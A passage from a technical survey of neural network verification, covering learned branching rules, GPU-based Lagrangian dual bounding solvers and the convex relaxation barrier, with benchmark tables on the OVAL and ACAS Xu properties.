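$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})\bigr),$$

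where $s$ is the score. The loss is zero once the better ReLU scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Pairs within a class add nothing, because many splits are about equally good and their exact order does not matter.

The trained network chose correctly on 83.1% of the validation examples. Lu and Kumar count a choice as correct if its improvement is above 0.9, by which they probably mean 90% of the best improvement available. A split with a literal improvement of 0.9 would nearly finish the subproblem, which does not fit searches that needed hundreds of splits.

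### When the learned choice is poor

One bad split tends to lead to more, because the two child subproblems often have almost the same features as their parent. The graph network is therefore likely to make a similar mistake on both, and the number of wasted subproblems then grows exponentially.

Lu and Kumar therefore check each split after making it. If the improvement is below 0.2, the verifier uses BaBSR to choose a second split, computes bounds for its children, and keeps the better of the two splits. The graph network supplied 93% to 96% of the splits on average, depending on the verified network. On the worst Base property, however, BaBSR supplied 65%.

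An optional extension uses these failures for further training during the search. When BaBSR has done better than the same learned choice at least twice, the verifier takes one small gradient step that raises the score of BaBSR's ReLU relative to that of the learned choice. The adjustment applies only to the property being verified.

### Half the time on average

Lu and Kumar compared the learned rule with BaBSR in otherwise identical verifiers. The time limit per property was one hour on Base and two hours on Wide and Deep. Each cell in the table below shows the average time, followed by the average number of branches on properties that every method solved.

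| Properties | BaBSR | Learned rule | Learned rule with online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy (467) | 545 s; 579 | 273 s; 286 | 209 s; 253 |
| Base, medium (773) | 1,370 s; 1,405 | 592 s; 583 | 556 s; 502 |
| Base, hard (426) | 3,128 s; 2,494 | 1,577 s; 995 | 1,369 s; 814 |
| Wide (300) | 4,137 s; 843 | 2,368 s; 387 | 2,179 s; 354 |
| Deep (250) | 4,016 s; 417 | 2,309 s; 209 | 2,220 s; 199 |

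The learned rule at least halved the number of branches in every row. It cut the time by at least half on Base and by 43% on the two larger networks. On the hard Base properties, timeouts fell from 41% to 22%, and to 18% with online training. The graph network had trained only on Base properties, most of them easy, so the rule carried over to harder properties and to networks about twice as large.

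The test properties probably exaggerate the gap, since Lu and Kumar had chosen them to be hard for BaBSR.

The graph network's learned splitting strategy did not carry over to different images. The version trained on CIFAR-10 did worse than BaBSR on all 20 properties tested on a network that classifies handwritten digits. A version trained on digits again outperformed BaBSR, cutting the average time from 878 to 623 seconds on the smallest digit network. MIPplanet, the integer-programming baseline, took only 411 seconds on that network, but it timed out on most properties of the two larger digit networks.

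Lu and Kumar also trained a version without the features from the linear program. On 50 hard properties, it took 1,341 seconds on average, compared with 1,026 for the full version and 2,467 for BaBSR. Most of the time saved over BaBSR therefore came from information that takes little compute to obtain, such as weights and intermediate bounds.

### Learning to bound and to attack

By 2021 the group could bound the output by solving a dual problem on a graphics processor, without a linear-programming solver. In *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021) trained a second graph network to help compute these bounds.

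Every choice of the dual variables gives a valid lower bound, and the solver adjusts them to raise that bound. The standard method, supergradient ascent, computes an uphill direction from the current solution and takes 500 steps. The second graph network, which has one node per dual variable, outputs the direction instead and takes only 100 steps. Here too, the network's errors don't affect correctness, because a bad direction only makes the bound looser.

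Jaeckle and colleagues prove that their architecture can reproduce supergradient ascent exactly, so with the right parameters it would do at least as well. But training may not find those parameters, and the learned method is not guaranteed to converge. If its bound for a subproblem doesn't improve on the parent's by a set margin, the verifier switches back to supergradient ascent.

The training data posed a problem because the subproblems a search visits depend on the bounds it computes. Jaeckle and colleagues first trained the network on subproblems from searches that used supergradient ascent. They then ran new searches with the partly trained network, added the new subproblems to the training data, and trained further.

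They tested each learned part on its own, then retrained the branching network to work with the learned bounds and tested both together. The time limit was one hour per property on all three networks, and each table cell gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

| Splits | Bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear program | 1,588 s; 10.6% | 2,918 s; 51.1% | 3,007 s; 54.0% |
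| learned | linear program | 753 s; 5.8% | 1,818 s; 21.3% | 1,967 s; 20.8% |
| BaBSR | supergradient ascent | 277 s; 4.5% | 624 s; 12.9% | 242 s; 4.0% |
| BaBSR | learned | 220 s; 2.9% | 514 s; 10.2% | 215 s; 2.8% |
| learned | learned | 131 s; 1.5% | 269 s; 5.0% | 76 s; 0.4% |

The largest speedup came from replacing the linear program, which ran on one processor core, with supergradient ascent on a graphics processor. This change involved no learning and made the verifier about 5 to 12 times faster. Learned bounds then saved 11% to 21% of the remaining time, and learned splits saved another 40% to 65%, so learning to choose the split was evidently more useful than learning the bounds.

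Jaeckle and Kumar (2021) applied the idea to false properties in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks*. Their attack, AdvGNN, uses a graph network shaped like the classifier under attack. Standard attacks such as PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and ignore the structure of the problem. Purely generative attacks rely on what they learned in training and often fail when adversarial examples are rare. AdvGNN was meant to combine the strengths of both. Jaeckle and Kumar report that it cut the time needed to find adversarial examples with small perturbations by more than 65% compared with PGD and two other standard attacks, and that it also worked well on networks it had not been trained on.

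### The contest with filtered smart branching

In the same year, other members of the group, De Palma and colleagues, introduced a hand-designed rule called FSB. They describe it as competitive with the learned rule "without its large offline training cost", and in their own test it did slightly better.

The two papers also allow an indirect comparison, because both measure how much time a GPU-based verifier saves when a new rule replaces BaBSR's.

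| Network | Time saved by the learned rule | Time saved by FSB |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 34% |
| Wide | 48% | 53% |
| Deep | 65% | 86% |

The two columns come from experiments with different bounding methods and different selections of OVAL properties, so small differences between them mean little. The results are still consistent with De Palma and colleagues' conclusion that FSB can match the learned rule.

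Faster bounding methods help explain this. Lu and Kumar designed their rule when a single bound took one to ten seconds to compute, so predicting the outcome of a split was much faster than trying it. By 2021 a verifier could try FSB's shortlisted splits quickly enough that there was less reason to predict their outcome.

OVAL-BaB, the group's public verifier, leaves out the learned rules and uses FSB, which works on a new network immediately. De Palma and colleagues say the drawback of learned rules is how much work they take to train. This matters most for a public tool, because its users bring networks that its developers have never seen. Lu and Kumar's rule relies on the type of data, the features and the bounding method staying as they were in training. The failure on digits suggests that a new data set would need a new graph network, and Jaeckle and colleagues trained a new one when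 they changed the bounding method.

### Reinforcement learning for repeated queries

Many users verify the same network repeatedly, for example a lane-detection model under different conditions. Swisa and Katz (2025) returned to learned branching with this case in mind in *Learning to Split*. They argue that a user can seldom know in advance which hand-designed rule will suit a network, and that the best rule may change during a search.

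They use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to estimate the long-term value of each action. Here an action is a choice of one ReLU and one of its two states. The agent's inputs are the bounds of each ReLU, the scores that existing rules (including BaBSR) assign to it, the depth of the subproblem, and the number of ReLUs still unfixed.

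The agent receives its penalty once the search below a split has finished. If $k$ ReLUs were unfixed at the time, the penalty is

$$-\frac{\text{number of splits actually made}}{2^k - 1},$$

where the denominator is the largest number of splits that could have been needed. This makes good and bad choices hard to tell apart high in the tree. Even with only 40 of an ACAS Xu network's 300 ReLUs unfixed, the denominator is about a trillion, so a subtree of 1,000 splits and one of 10,000 both earn a penalty of practically zero.

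That may be one reason training from scratch brought no gain. Swisa and Katz first had the agent learn from the choices of existing rules for 5,000 steps, then let it explore for another 40,000. Training took about two hours per agent.

They built the rule into Marabou and trained one agent for the standard ACAS Xu safety properties and another for the robustness of a single ACAS Xu network. All the rules used the same method for the first three levels of the tree. Each query had a one-hour limit, and the averages count a timeout as an hour.

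| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Safety: average time | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Robustness: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

Polarity prioritizes ReLUs whose input range is balanced around zero, and Pseudo-Impact prioritizes those that have had the most effect when split earlier. Swisa and Katz report time savings of 5.88% to 56.20%, but the larger figure comes from the comparison with Pseudo-Impact, by far the weakest rule. Compared with Polarity, the fastest of the older rules, the agent took 10% less time on the safety test and 6% less on the robustness test. It also needed slightly more iterations of the solver's main loop than Polarity in both tests, although Swisa and Katz claim a substantial reduction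 in their abstract.

The safety results cover 170 of the 180 queries. If the missing ten were the training queries, the agent trained on at most ten of the 45 networks and still did well across all of them. For robustness, Swisa and Katz say that they trained on about 5% of the queries and tested on the rest, but the results cover 2,970 of the 3,000 queries, so they may include some training queries.

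Swisa and Katz did not test their agent against FSB or the Oxford group's graph network. They cite the 2021 paper by Jaeckle and colleagues under another author's name and describe it as work that guides "node selection". They say their own method differs because it learns the branching rule itself, but the Oxford network had already done that.

### When does training pay for itself?

Jaeckle and colleagues argue that training is a one-time cost, which a user recovers by running the verifier often enough. If training takes time $C$, and the average time per property falls from $t_0$ to $t_1$, the number of properties needed to break even is

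$$N = \frac{C}{t_0 - t_1}.$$

For Swisa and Katz's robustness agent, $C$ is 7,200 seconds. The agent saves about 20.5 seconds per query compared with Polarity, so the total time saved exceeds the training time after about 350 queries. Their test had more than eight times that many. The safety agent saved more time per query and reached that point after about 92 queries.

It is harder to tell whether Lu and Kumar's training saved more computing time than it took, because the published figures differ. Jaeckle and colleagues say generating the examples took less than 24 hours on ten CPUs and training took about six more hours, which makes at most 246 hours of computing. But 23,881 examples at 200 seconds each come to about 1,330 hours. The two figures would match if each CPU had five or six cores. Over all 2,216 test properties, the learned rule saved about 650 hours compared with BaBSR, which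 falls between the two estimates.

Training a network is harder to justify when the verifier is already fast, because the network can save less time. The network for learning bounds took 72 hours to train, including the time to prepare its data. Compared with supergradient ascent, it saved 58 seconds per property on Base and about 38 hours over the whole benchmark, so it would have needed roughly twice as many properties to make up for its training time.

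The baseline matters just as much. All these estimates for the Oxford networks compare the learned branching rule with BaBSR's, because that was the best available when Lu and Kumar began. In De Palma and colleagues' test, the learned rule saved no time on average compared with FSB, so on those networks it would never have made up for its training time, however many properties were verified.

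## How do Lagrangian dual solvers replace a linear-programming solver?

A better branching rule reduces the number of linear programs that a verifier has to solve, but each one still takes just as long, nearly ten seconds on the Deep network. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, replaced the general-purpose solver with two of their own. Both work on the same triangle relaxation but use only the operations used to run and train neural networks, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound hundreds of subproblems at once.

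### What a general solver misses

BaBSR uses Gurobi, a general-purpose linear-programming solver that doesn't exploit the structure of a neural network. For example, the first layer of the Base network is a convolution with only 384 weights, but writing it as ordinary linear constraints produces a 2,048 × 3,072 matrix that repeats those weights many times. Gurobi also runs on CPU cores, which can handle only a few subproblems at a time, while a search may have hundreds to solve.

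A solver that approaches the relaxation's minimum from above also gives no valid bound if stopped early, because its intermediate values may lie above the network's true minimum. The dual simplex method, which Gurobi used in these experiments, does give a valid bound when stopped early, but each step takes a lot of computation and the bound stays loose for many steps.

### Prices in place of constraints

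Lagrangian duality gives bounds that are valid from the start. Suppose the task is to minimise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$. Drop the constraint and charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit by which $x$ violates it:

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda\, g(x).$$

Any $x$ that satisfies the constraint still has the value $f(x)$, because $g(x)$ is zero there. The new problem also allows every other $x$, so its minimum cannot be higher than the original one. This is called weak duality, and it holds for any multiplier on $g(x)$, positive or negative. These multipliers are called Lagrange multipliers, and the dual problem is to find the ones that give the highest lower bound.

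An algorithm that searches for good multipliers can therefore stop at any time and still return a valid bound. This "anytime" property suits branch-and-bound because the verifier can discard a subproblem as soon as some set of multipliers gives a bound above zero. If the bound is still negative and has almost stopped rising, splitting the subproblem is a better use of time than refining the bound further.

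After a split, each child can start from its parent's multipliers. Fixing a ReLU only removes possibilities from the minimisation, so with the same multipliers the child's bound is at least as high as the parent's. If contradictory splits leave even the relaxation with no solution, the dual is unbounded above. Given enough steps, its bound rises past zero and the verifier discards the subproblem as it would any other.

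### The earlier dual

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, had already built an anytime verifier at DeepMind. They put a multiplier on every equation in the network: $\mu$ on the linear layers and $\lambda$ on the activation functions. They maximise the violation of a property and look for upper bounds, but in the canonical form their dual is

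$$d(\mu, \lambda) = \min \; \hat{x}_n + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \mu_k^{T}\bigl(\hat{x}_k - W_k x_{k-1} - b_k\bigr) + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda_k^{T}\bigl(x_k - \max(\hat{x}_k, 0)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{x}_n$ stands for $W_n x_{n-1} + b_n$. The only remaining constraints are the input region and the range of each hidden value, which come from the intermediate bounds.

With the equations gone, nothing connects one hidden value to another, so the solver can minimise over each separately. It sets each ReLU output $x$ to the top or bottom of its range, depending on the sign of its total coefficient. Each ReLU input $\hat{x}$ appears in a function of one variable whose minimum is easy to find.

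Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the formula is equivalent to the dual of Planet's linear program, even though it contains the exact ReLU and not the triangle. This is because $\mu \hat{x} - \lambda \max(\hat{x}, 0)$ is a linear function of the point $(\hat{x}, \max(\hat{x}, 0))$ on the ReLU's graph, and a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull. The convex hull of the graph is the triangle.

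Their method also covers sigmoid and tanh activations, and input regions with discrete limits, such as a cap on how many pixels an attacker may change. It solves the dual with a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks.

### Cutting the network between layers

Bunel and colleagues relax fewer constraints. They use Lagrangian Decomposition, a technique that Guignard and Kim described in 1987, which splits a problem into parts that are easy to solve and then charges for disagreement between them. For a neural network it works like this:

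1. Replace each unstable ReLU with its triangle.
2. Divide the constraints into groups. The first contains the input region and the first linear layer. Each later group contains one layer of ReLUs and the linear layer after it.
3. Observe that neighbouring groups share only the ReLU inputs $\hat{x}_k$. Give each group its own copy: $\hat{x}^A_k$ for the group that produces these values and $\hat{x}^B_k$ for the group that receives them.
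4. Require the copies to be equal, which leaves the problem unchanged.
5. Drop that requirement and charge a price $\rho_k$ for disagreement instead.

The result is a lower bound for any choice of $\rho$:

$$q(\rho) = \min \; \hat{x}^A_n + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \rho_k^{T}\bigl(\hat{x}^B_k - \hat{x}^A_k\bigr).$$

No variable now belongs to more than one group, so the minimisation falls apart into one small problem per group. Within a group it falls apart again, into one problem per ReLU. Apart from constants that come from the biases, a ReLU with input $\hat{x}$ and output $x$ contributes

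$$\rho\, \hat{x} - \hat{\nu}\, x,$$

where $\hat{\nu}$ is the backward coefficient, a sum of the next layer's prices weighted by the connections to them. (For the last hidden layer, the output plays the part of the next layer and has a price of $-1$.)

This is a linear function on a triangle, so its minimum is at one of the three corners:

| Corner $(\hat{x}, x)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|
| $(l, 0)$ | $\rho\, l$ |
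| $(0, 0)$ | $0$ |
| $(u, u)$ | $(\rho - \hat{\nu})\, u$ |

The solver computes these three numbers and keeps the smallest. A stable ReLU is simpler because the function is linear on a line segment, so the solver only compares its values at the two ends. In the first group, the solver minimises $-\rho_1^{T} W_1 x_0$ over the input region. If the region is a box, it does this by setting each input to one end of its range. These steps replace the linear program with a few multiplications and comparisons per unit.

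The method also works for sigmoid activations. Bunel and colleagues derive the sigmoid's convex hull and show that each unit's problem can still be solved exactly. The solution lies at an end of one of the hull's pieces or at a point where a derivative is zero, and there are only a few such points to check.

### The toy network in the dual

The toy network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs, so it has only two Lagrange multipliers, $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$. Both ReLUs have $l = -4$, $u = 4$ and a backward coefficient of 1. A ReLU with multiplier $\rho$ therefore contributes the smallest of $-4\rho$, $0$ and $4\rho - 4$. The inputs contribute the minimum of $-(\rho_a - \rho_b)(x_1 + x_2)$ over the square, which is $-4\,|\rho_a - \rho_b|$.

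| Prices $(\rho_a, \rho_b)$ | Inputs | ReLU $a$ | ReLU $b$ | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | $-4$ | $-4$ | $-8$ |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 0 | $-2$ | $-2$ | $-4$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0 | $-4$ | $-4$ | $-8$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $-4$ | $-4$ | $-4$ | $-12$ |

All four bounds are valid, but only the second proves that $y > -5$. Setting the multipliers to zero gives $-8$, the same bound as interval arithmetic, and De Palma and colleagues note that the two match in general. With no penalty for disagreement, both ReLUs take the corner $(4, 4)$, which no actual input can produce. A multiplier of one half penalizes large inputs enough to raise the bound to $-4$, which is the optimum of Planet's relaxation and, on this network, the true minimum.

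### Tighter for the same multipliers

Bunel and colleagues prove that their dual is never worse than the earlier one when both use the same multipliers on the linear layers. For a ReLU network and any $\mu$ and $\lambda$,

$$q(\mu) \ge d(\mu, \lambda).$$

In the toy network, the difference arises because the earlier dual chooses each ReLU's input and output separately. With $\mu = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $\lambda = (0, 0)$, it pairs an input of $-4$ with an output of 4, which is far outside the triangle, and gives a bound of $-12$. Changing $\lambda$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ raises the bound to $-8$. The new dual has no $\lambda$ to choose and gives a bound of $-4$.

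The proof makes the same comparison in general. All three corners of the triangle lie on the graph of the ReLU, so $x = \max(\hat{x}, 0)$ at each of them. At a corner, the new dual's contribution can therefore be rewritten as

$$\mu \hat{x} - \hat{\nu} x = \bigl[\mu \hat{x} - \lambda \max(\hat{x}, 0)\bigr] + \bigl[(\lambda - \hat{\nu})\, x\bigr].$$

The new dual minimises the sum of the two brackets, with the same corner in both. The earlier dual minimises each bracket separately and adds the results. Because the two separate minimisations can use different corners, their total is equal to or lower than the new dual's minimum. The terms for the inputs are the same in both duals.

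In a longer version of the conference paper, De Palma and colleagues add that the two bounds are equal when $\lambda$ equals the backward coefficients $\hat{\nu}$, because the second bracket is then zero. In the toy network this means $\lambda = (1, 1)$. So the decomposition is the earlier dual with half of its variables already set to their best values. On the Base network, this leaves 3,172 multipliers to find instead of 6,344. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that Salman and colleagues gave this restricted form in a 2019 appendix, but did not study its advantages for iterative solvers or its link to Lagrangian Decomposition.

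The theorem does not imply that the new dual is faster, so only experiments can show which dual gets further in the same time. Both have the same maximum, but each step takes longer on the new one because its subproblems are more complicated. The group's implementation could take 260 supergradient steps on the old dual in the time it needed for 160 on the new one.

### Two ways to find good prices

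For any fixed choice of the hidden values, the expression inside $q$ is linear in $\rho$. The function $q$ is the minimum of all these linear functions, so it is concave and has no false peaks, but it does have kinks where the gradient isn't defined. A supergradient, which replaces the gradient there, is the slope of any linear function that attains the minimum at that point. In this problem it is simply the disagreement between the copies, and the update is

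$$\rho_k \leftarrow \rho_k + \alpha\,\bigl(\hat{x}^B_k - \hat{x}^A_k\bigr),$$

with a step size $\alpha$. If the receiving group's copy is too high, its price goes up. In practice Bunel and colleagues use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each variable, and shrink the step size as the solver proceeds.

On the toy network, one step can be enough. When the Lagrange multipliers are $(0, 0)$, the ReLUs' copies of their inputs are $(4, 4)$. The first group's coefficients are all zero, so every input gives it the same value. If the solver breaks this tie at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the first group's copies are $(0, 0)$ and the disagreement is $(4, 4)$. A step of size $\tfrac18$ then moves the multipliers to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which gives the bound of $-4$.

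The paper's formula breaks ties differently, taking the upper end of each range. Then $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, the first group's copies are $(4, -4)$, and the disagreement is $(0, 8)$. The same step now leads to $(0, 1)$, where the bound is $-12$, worse than at the start. Because supergradient steps can lower the bound, the step size must be chosen carefully. The published pseudo-code returns the last bound, although a verifier could safely keep the best one it has computed.

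The group's other solver uses a proximal method, which has less trouble with step sizes. It adds a quadratic penalty on disagreement,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{2\eta_k}\,\bigl\|\hat{x}^B_k - \hat{x}^A_k\bigr\|^2,$$

and alternates between reducing the penalised objective and updating the prices by the disagreement divided by $\eta_k$. A large $\eta_k$ makes the minimisation easier but keeps the price changes small.

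The penalty makes the groups depend on each other again, so the minimisation no longer has a closed-form solution. Bunel and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current point, finds that approximation's minimum using the same corner calculation as before, and moves part of the way towards it. The true objective is quadratic along the line to that minimum, so a formula gives the best distance to move. The solver does this one layer at a time, which speeds up convergence because each layer can use the latest values of its neighbours.

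In the experiments, the proximal solver made only two passes over the layers before each update of the dual variables $\rho$, so it never fully minimised the penalised objective. The final bound is still valid because it is $q(\rho)$, which excludes the penalty and which the corner calculation evaluates exactly.

### Starting points and batches

Neither solver needs to start with its multipliers at zero. De Palma and colleagues prove that every propagation bound for a ReLU network, including those of Wong and Kolter and of CROWN, equals $q(\rho)$ for multipliers $\rho$ that the same backward pass computes. For the Wong–Kolter bound, a ReLU's multiplier is its backward coefficient times the slope of the triangle's upper side. In the toy network this is $1 \times \tfrac12$ for both ReLUs, so the solver would start at the optimum. On larger networks it starts at the propagation bound and improves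 on it. The 2020 experiments initialized the solvers this way for stand-alone bounds. During a search, the solvers started from the parent subproblem's multipliers.

The calculations closely resemble standard deep-learning operations. Computing $W_{k+1}^{T} \rho_{k+1}$ is like propagating a gradient backward through a layer, and computing $W_{k+1} x_k + b_{k+1}$ is the ordinary forward pass. Bunel and colleagues could therefore build both solvers from PyTorch's GPU routines, including its fast convolutions.

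The same routines that process many examples together during training can process many bounding problems together. A batch can contain the lower and upper bounds of all the units in a layer, or it can contain different subproblems in the search tree, 300 at a time on the Base network and 200 on the Wide and Deep networks.

### Bounds without splitting

The first experiment compared the bounds alone. Bunel and colleagues trained a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier, with the same layers as the Wide network, on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested it at 12/255. For each test image, they computed upper bounds on the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score. A robustness proof needs lower bounds, but the two calculations are symmetric, so the choice should make little difference to a comparison of solvers.

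The paper compares its two new solvers with Gurobi, run to the optimum on four CPU cores, the Wong–Kolter bound, and DSG+, which is the earlier dual with Adam updates. It sets the number of steps so that DSG+ and the new solvers take the same average time on the GPU.

Gurobi was by far the slowest, and Wong–Kolter was the fastest but gave the loosest bounds. Among the three methods given equal time, supergradient ascent on the new dual gave consistently tighter bounds than DSG+, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average. The results are plotted as distributions, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

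Two further comparisons help explain the ranking. The first evaluated the new dual at the final multipliers from DSG+, as the theorem suggests. This usually improved the bound, but optimising the new dual from the start was better in the vast majority of cases. The second stopped Gurobi at its first step after the time that 400 proximal steps would take. Gurobi's bounds became much worse, with no comparable saving in time, because individual dual simplex steps take so long.

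The advantage over DSG+ was larger on an ordinarily trained network, tested at 5/255. For some images, the DSG+ bounds were still rather loose after 1,040 steps.

De Palma and colleagues repeated the experiment with CROWN as the starting point. CROWN was about as fast as Wong–Kolter and much tighter on average. The dual solvers took roughly a thousand times as long as CROWN, but a few of their steps were enough to eliminate CROWN's loosest bounds. Whether the tighter bounds are worth the extra time depends on how much splitting they avoid.

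### Bounds inside the search

For complete verification, Bunel and colleagues put each solver into BaBSR and ran it on all 2,216 OVAL properties, with a one-hour limit per property. The branching rule and the method for intermediate bounds stayed the same. Each cell gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, one CPU core | 1,589 s; 10.6% | 2,912 s; 50.7% | 3,007 s; 54.0% |
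| DSG+, GPU | 427 s; 6.5% | 1,049 s; 20.0% | 509 s; 9.6% |
| Supergradient, GPU | 377 s; 5.8% | 920 s; 18.0% | 390 s; 7.2% |
| Proximal, GPU | 369 s; 5.8% | 891 s; 18.0% | 385 s; 6.8% |

The proximal solver made BaBSR three to eight times as fast. But most of that gain came from running any dual method on a GPU, since the earlier dual method had already made BaBSR three to six times as fast. Lagrangian Decomposition then cut the remaining time by 12% to 24%, depending on the network and the solver. The proximal solver's lead over supergradient ascent was only 1% to 3%.

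The results on the easier Base properties show that a verifier can gain from looser bounds when they are faster to compute. On the 1,240 properties that Lu and Kumar had classed as easy or medium, Gurobi took just under a second per subproblem, while the proximal solver took about 0.04 seconds. The proximal version needed about 2.3 times as many subproblems, presumably because it stopped short of the optimum. It also timed out on about four properties, all of which Gurobi had solved.

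Comparing a GPU with a single CPU core favours the GPU. Bunel and colleagues argue that parallelism is a large part of what their methods offer. That is reasonable for a user who owns a GPU, but it makes the algorithm's contribution hard to separate from the hardware's. De Palma and colleagues later gave Gurobi six cores and let it bound several subproblems at once, but they used the properties from their FSB experiment, so the times are not comparable with those above.

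| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, six CPU cores | 1,352 s; 25% | 1,237 s; 17% | 783 s; 7% |
| Wong–Kolter and CROWN, GPU | 2,418 s; 66% | 3,043 s; 84% | 2,055 s; 53% |
| DSG+, GPU | 813 s; 20% | 639 s; 13% | 257 s; 4% |
| Supergradient, GPU | 776 s; 19% | 562 s; 12% | 229 s; 3% |
| Proximal, GPU | 809 s; 20% | 499 s; 10% | 207 s; 3% |

The proximal solver's advantage over Gurobi was smaller here, a factor of 1.7 on Base, 2.5 on Wide and 3.8 on Deep. It performed about as well as DSG+ on Base, so the new dual's benefit is clearer on the larger networks. OVAL tells users of its public code that dual algorithms outperform Gurobi on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons, which suggests that a general solver is still a sensible choice for smaller networks.

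The propagation bounds did worst of all, although they ran on the same GPU and took far less time to compute. On Base, the verifier using them worked through an average of 726,000 subproblems per property and still timed out on two thirds of the properties. De Palma and colleagues point out that a propagation method starts afresh on every subproblem, whereas a dual solver continues from the parent's multipliers, so its work accumulates down the tree. At least for these networks, the tighter bounds were worth the thousandfold difference in time.

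### The ceiling

However long a dual solver runs, its bound cannot exceed the optimum of Planet's relaxation, which is the value Gurobi would have returned. De Palma and colleagues derive this from linear-programming duality, which guarantees that the maximum of $q$ equals the minimum of the linear program.

The optimum of the Planet relaxation is often too loose to verify a property without branching. Even with Gurobi's exact optimum for every subproblem, BaBSR needed hundreds of subproblems on the easy Base properties and thousands on the hard ones. A faster solver for the same relaxation solves these subproblems sooner, but they still have to be solved. OVAL's code lists a later method, β-CROWN, as another solver for the Planet relaxation, and it can't produce a tighter bound than this optimum if it uses the same intermediate bounds.

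Tighter intermediate bounds would improve the best bound the solver can reach, because they shrink the triangle relaxations of the ReLUs. But Bunel and colleagues kept BaBSR's quick-to-compute intermediate bounds. Computing them with the dual solver would have been slow, because a GPU can handle a whole layer at once but has to process the layers in order.

The triangle is the deeper limitation because it constrains each ReLU separately. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) identifies this as the main weakness of earlier Lagrangian methods and combines the decomposition with zonotopes, a family of shapes that preserve some of the dependence between neurons. Other relaxations tighter than Planet's existed by 2020, but they need either a number of variables that grows with the square of the network's size or, in one case, exponentially many constraints.

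## Can bounds tighter than the single-neuron relaxation be made affordable?

The dual solvers cannot produce bounds tighter than the optimum of the Planet relaxation, and neither can most other fast bounding methods. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to any method that relaxes each ReLU separately, and named it the convex relaxation barrier. A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting, or by using a relaxation that describes more of the network at once. The Oxford group tried the second approach with a relaxation that has exponentially many constraints, and built GPU solvers that never have to list them all.

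### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues consider every method that replaces each activation function with a convex lower limit and a concave upper limit. For a ReLU, the tightest such limits are the sides of Planet's triangle. CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method use looser limits, so they cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle. Solving the dual problem instead does not tighten the bounds either. Dvijotham and colleagues had shown this for ReLU networks, and Salman and colleagues extend this result to other activation functions.

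To measure how far this optimum is from the true value, Salman and colleagues solved two linear programs for every hidden unit to get the best possible intermediate bounds, and then one more for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

The table below shows some of their results for small digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. Counting every image that a verifier cannot prove robust gives an upper bound on this error.

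| Training | $\epsilon$ | Robust error, from an exact solver | Upper bound, best triangle relaxation | Upper bound, Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| to tighten the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The first two rows give ranges because the exact solver reached its one-hour limit on some images. The best triangle relaxation left at least 17 percentage points of avoidable uncertainty in the first row and 27 in the second. It improved on the Wong–Kolter bound by only about ten points and took far more computation. The barrier had little effect on the network in the last row, which had been trained in a way that made it easy to verify.

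Salman and colleagues also measured the largest perturbation size that each method could certify, using ten images per data set. On digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest adversarial perturbation that a PGD attack found was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified size. Some of that gap may arise because PGD can miss the nearest adversarial example, so the comparison with an exact solver is stronger evidence.

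### A ReLU together with its inputs

The triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU's output using only the weighted sum that enters it, so all combinations of inputs with the same sum get the same bounds. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together, which lets the bound on the output depend on each input separately.

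Their example is a ReLU with two inputs between 0 and 1 and output

$$h = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5,\; 0).$$

The weighted sum runs from $-1.5$ to $0.5$, so the sloping side of the triangle is $h \le \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)$. At the input $(1, 0)$ this allows $h = 0.25$, although the true output is 0. The triangle depends only on the sum of the inputs, so it cannot exclude that value at $(1, 0)$ without also excluding it at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Any convex relaxation must allow $h = 0.25$ at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because that input is halfway between $(0,0)$, where $h = 0$, and $(1,1)$, where $h = 0.5$.

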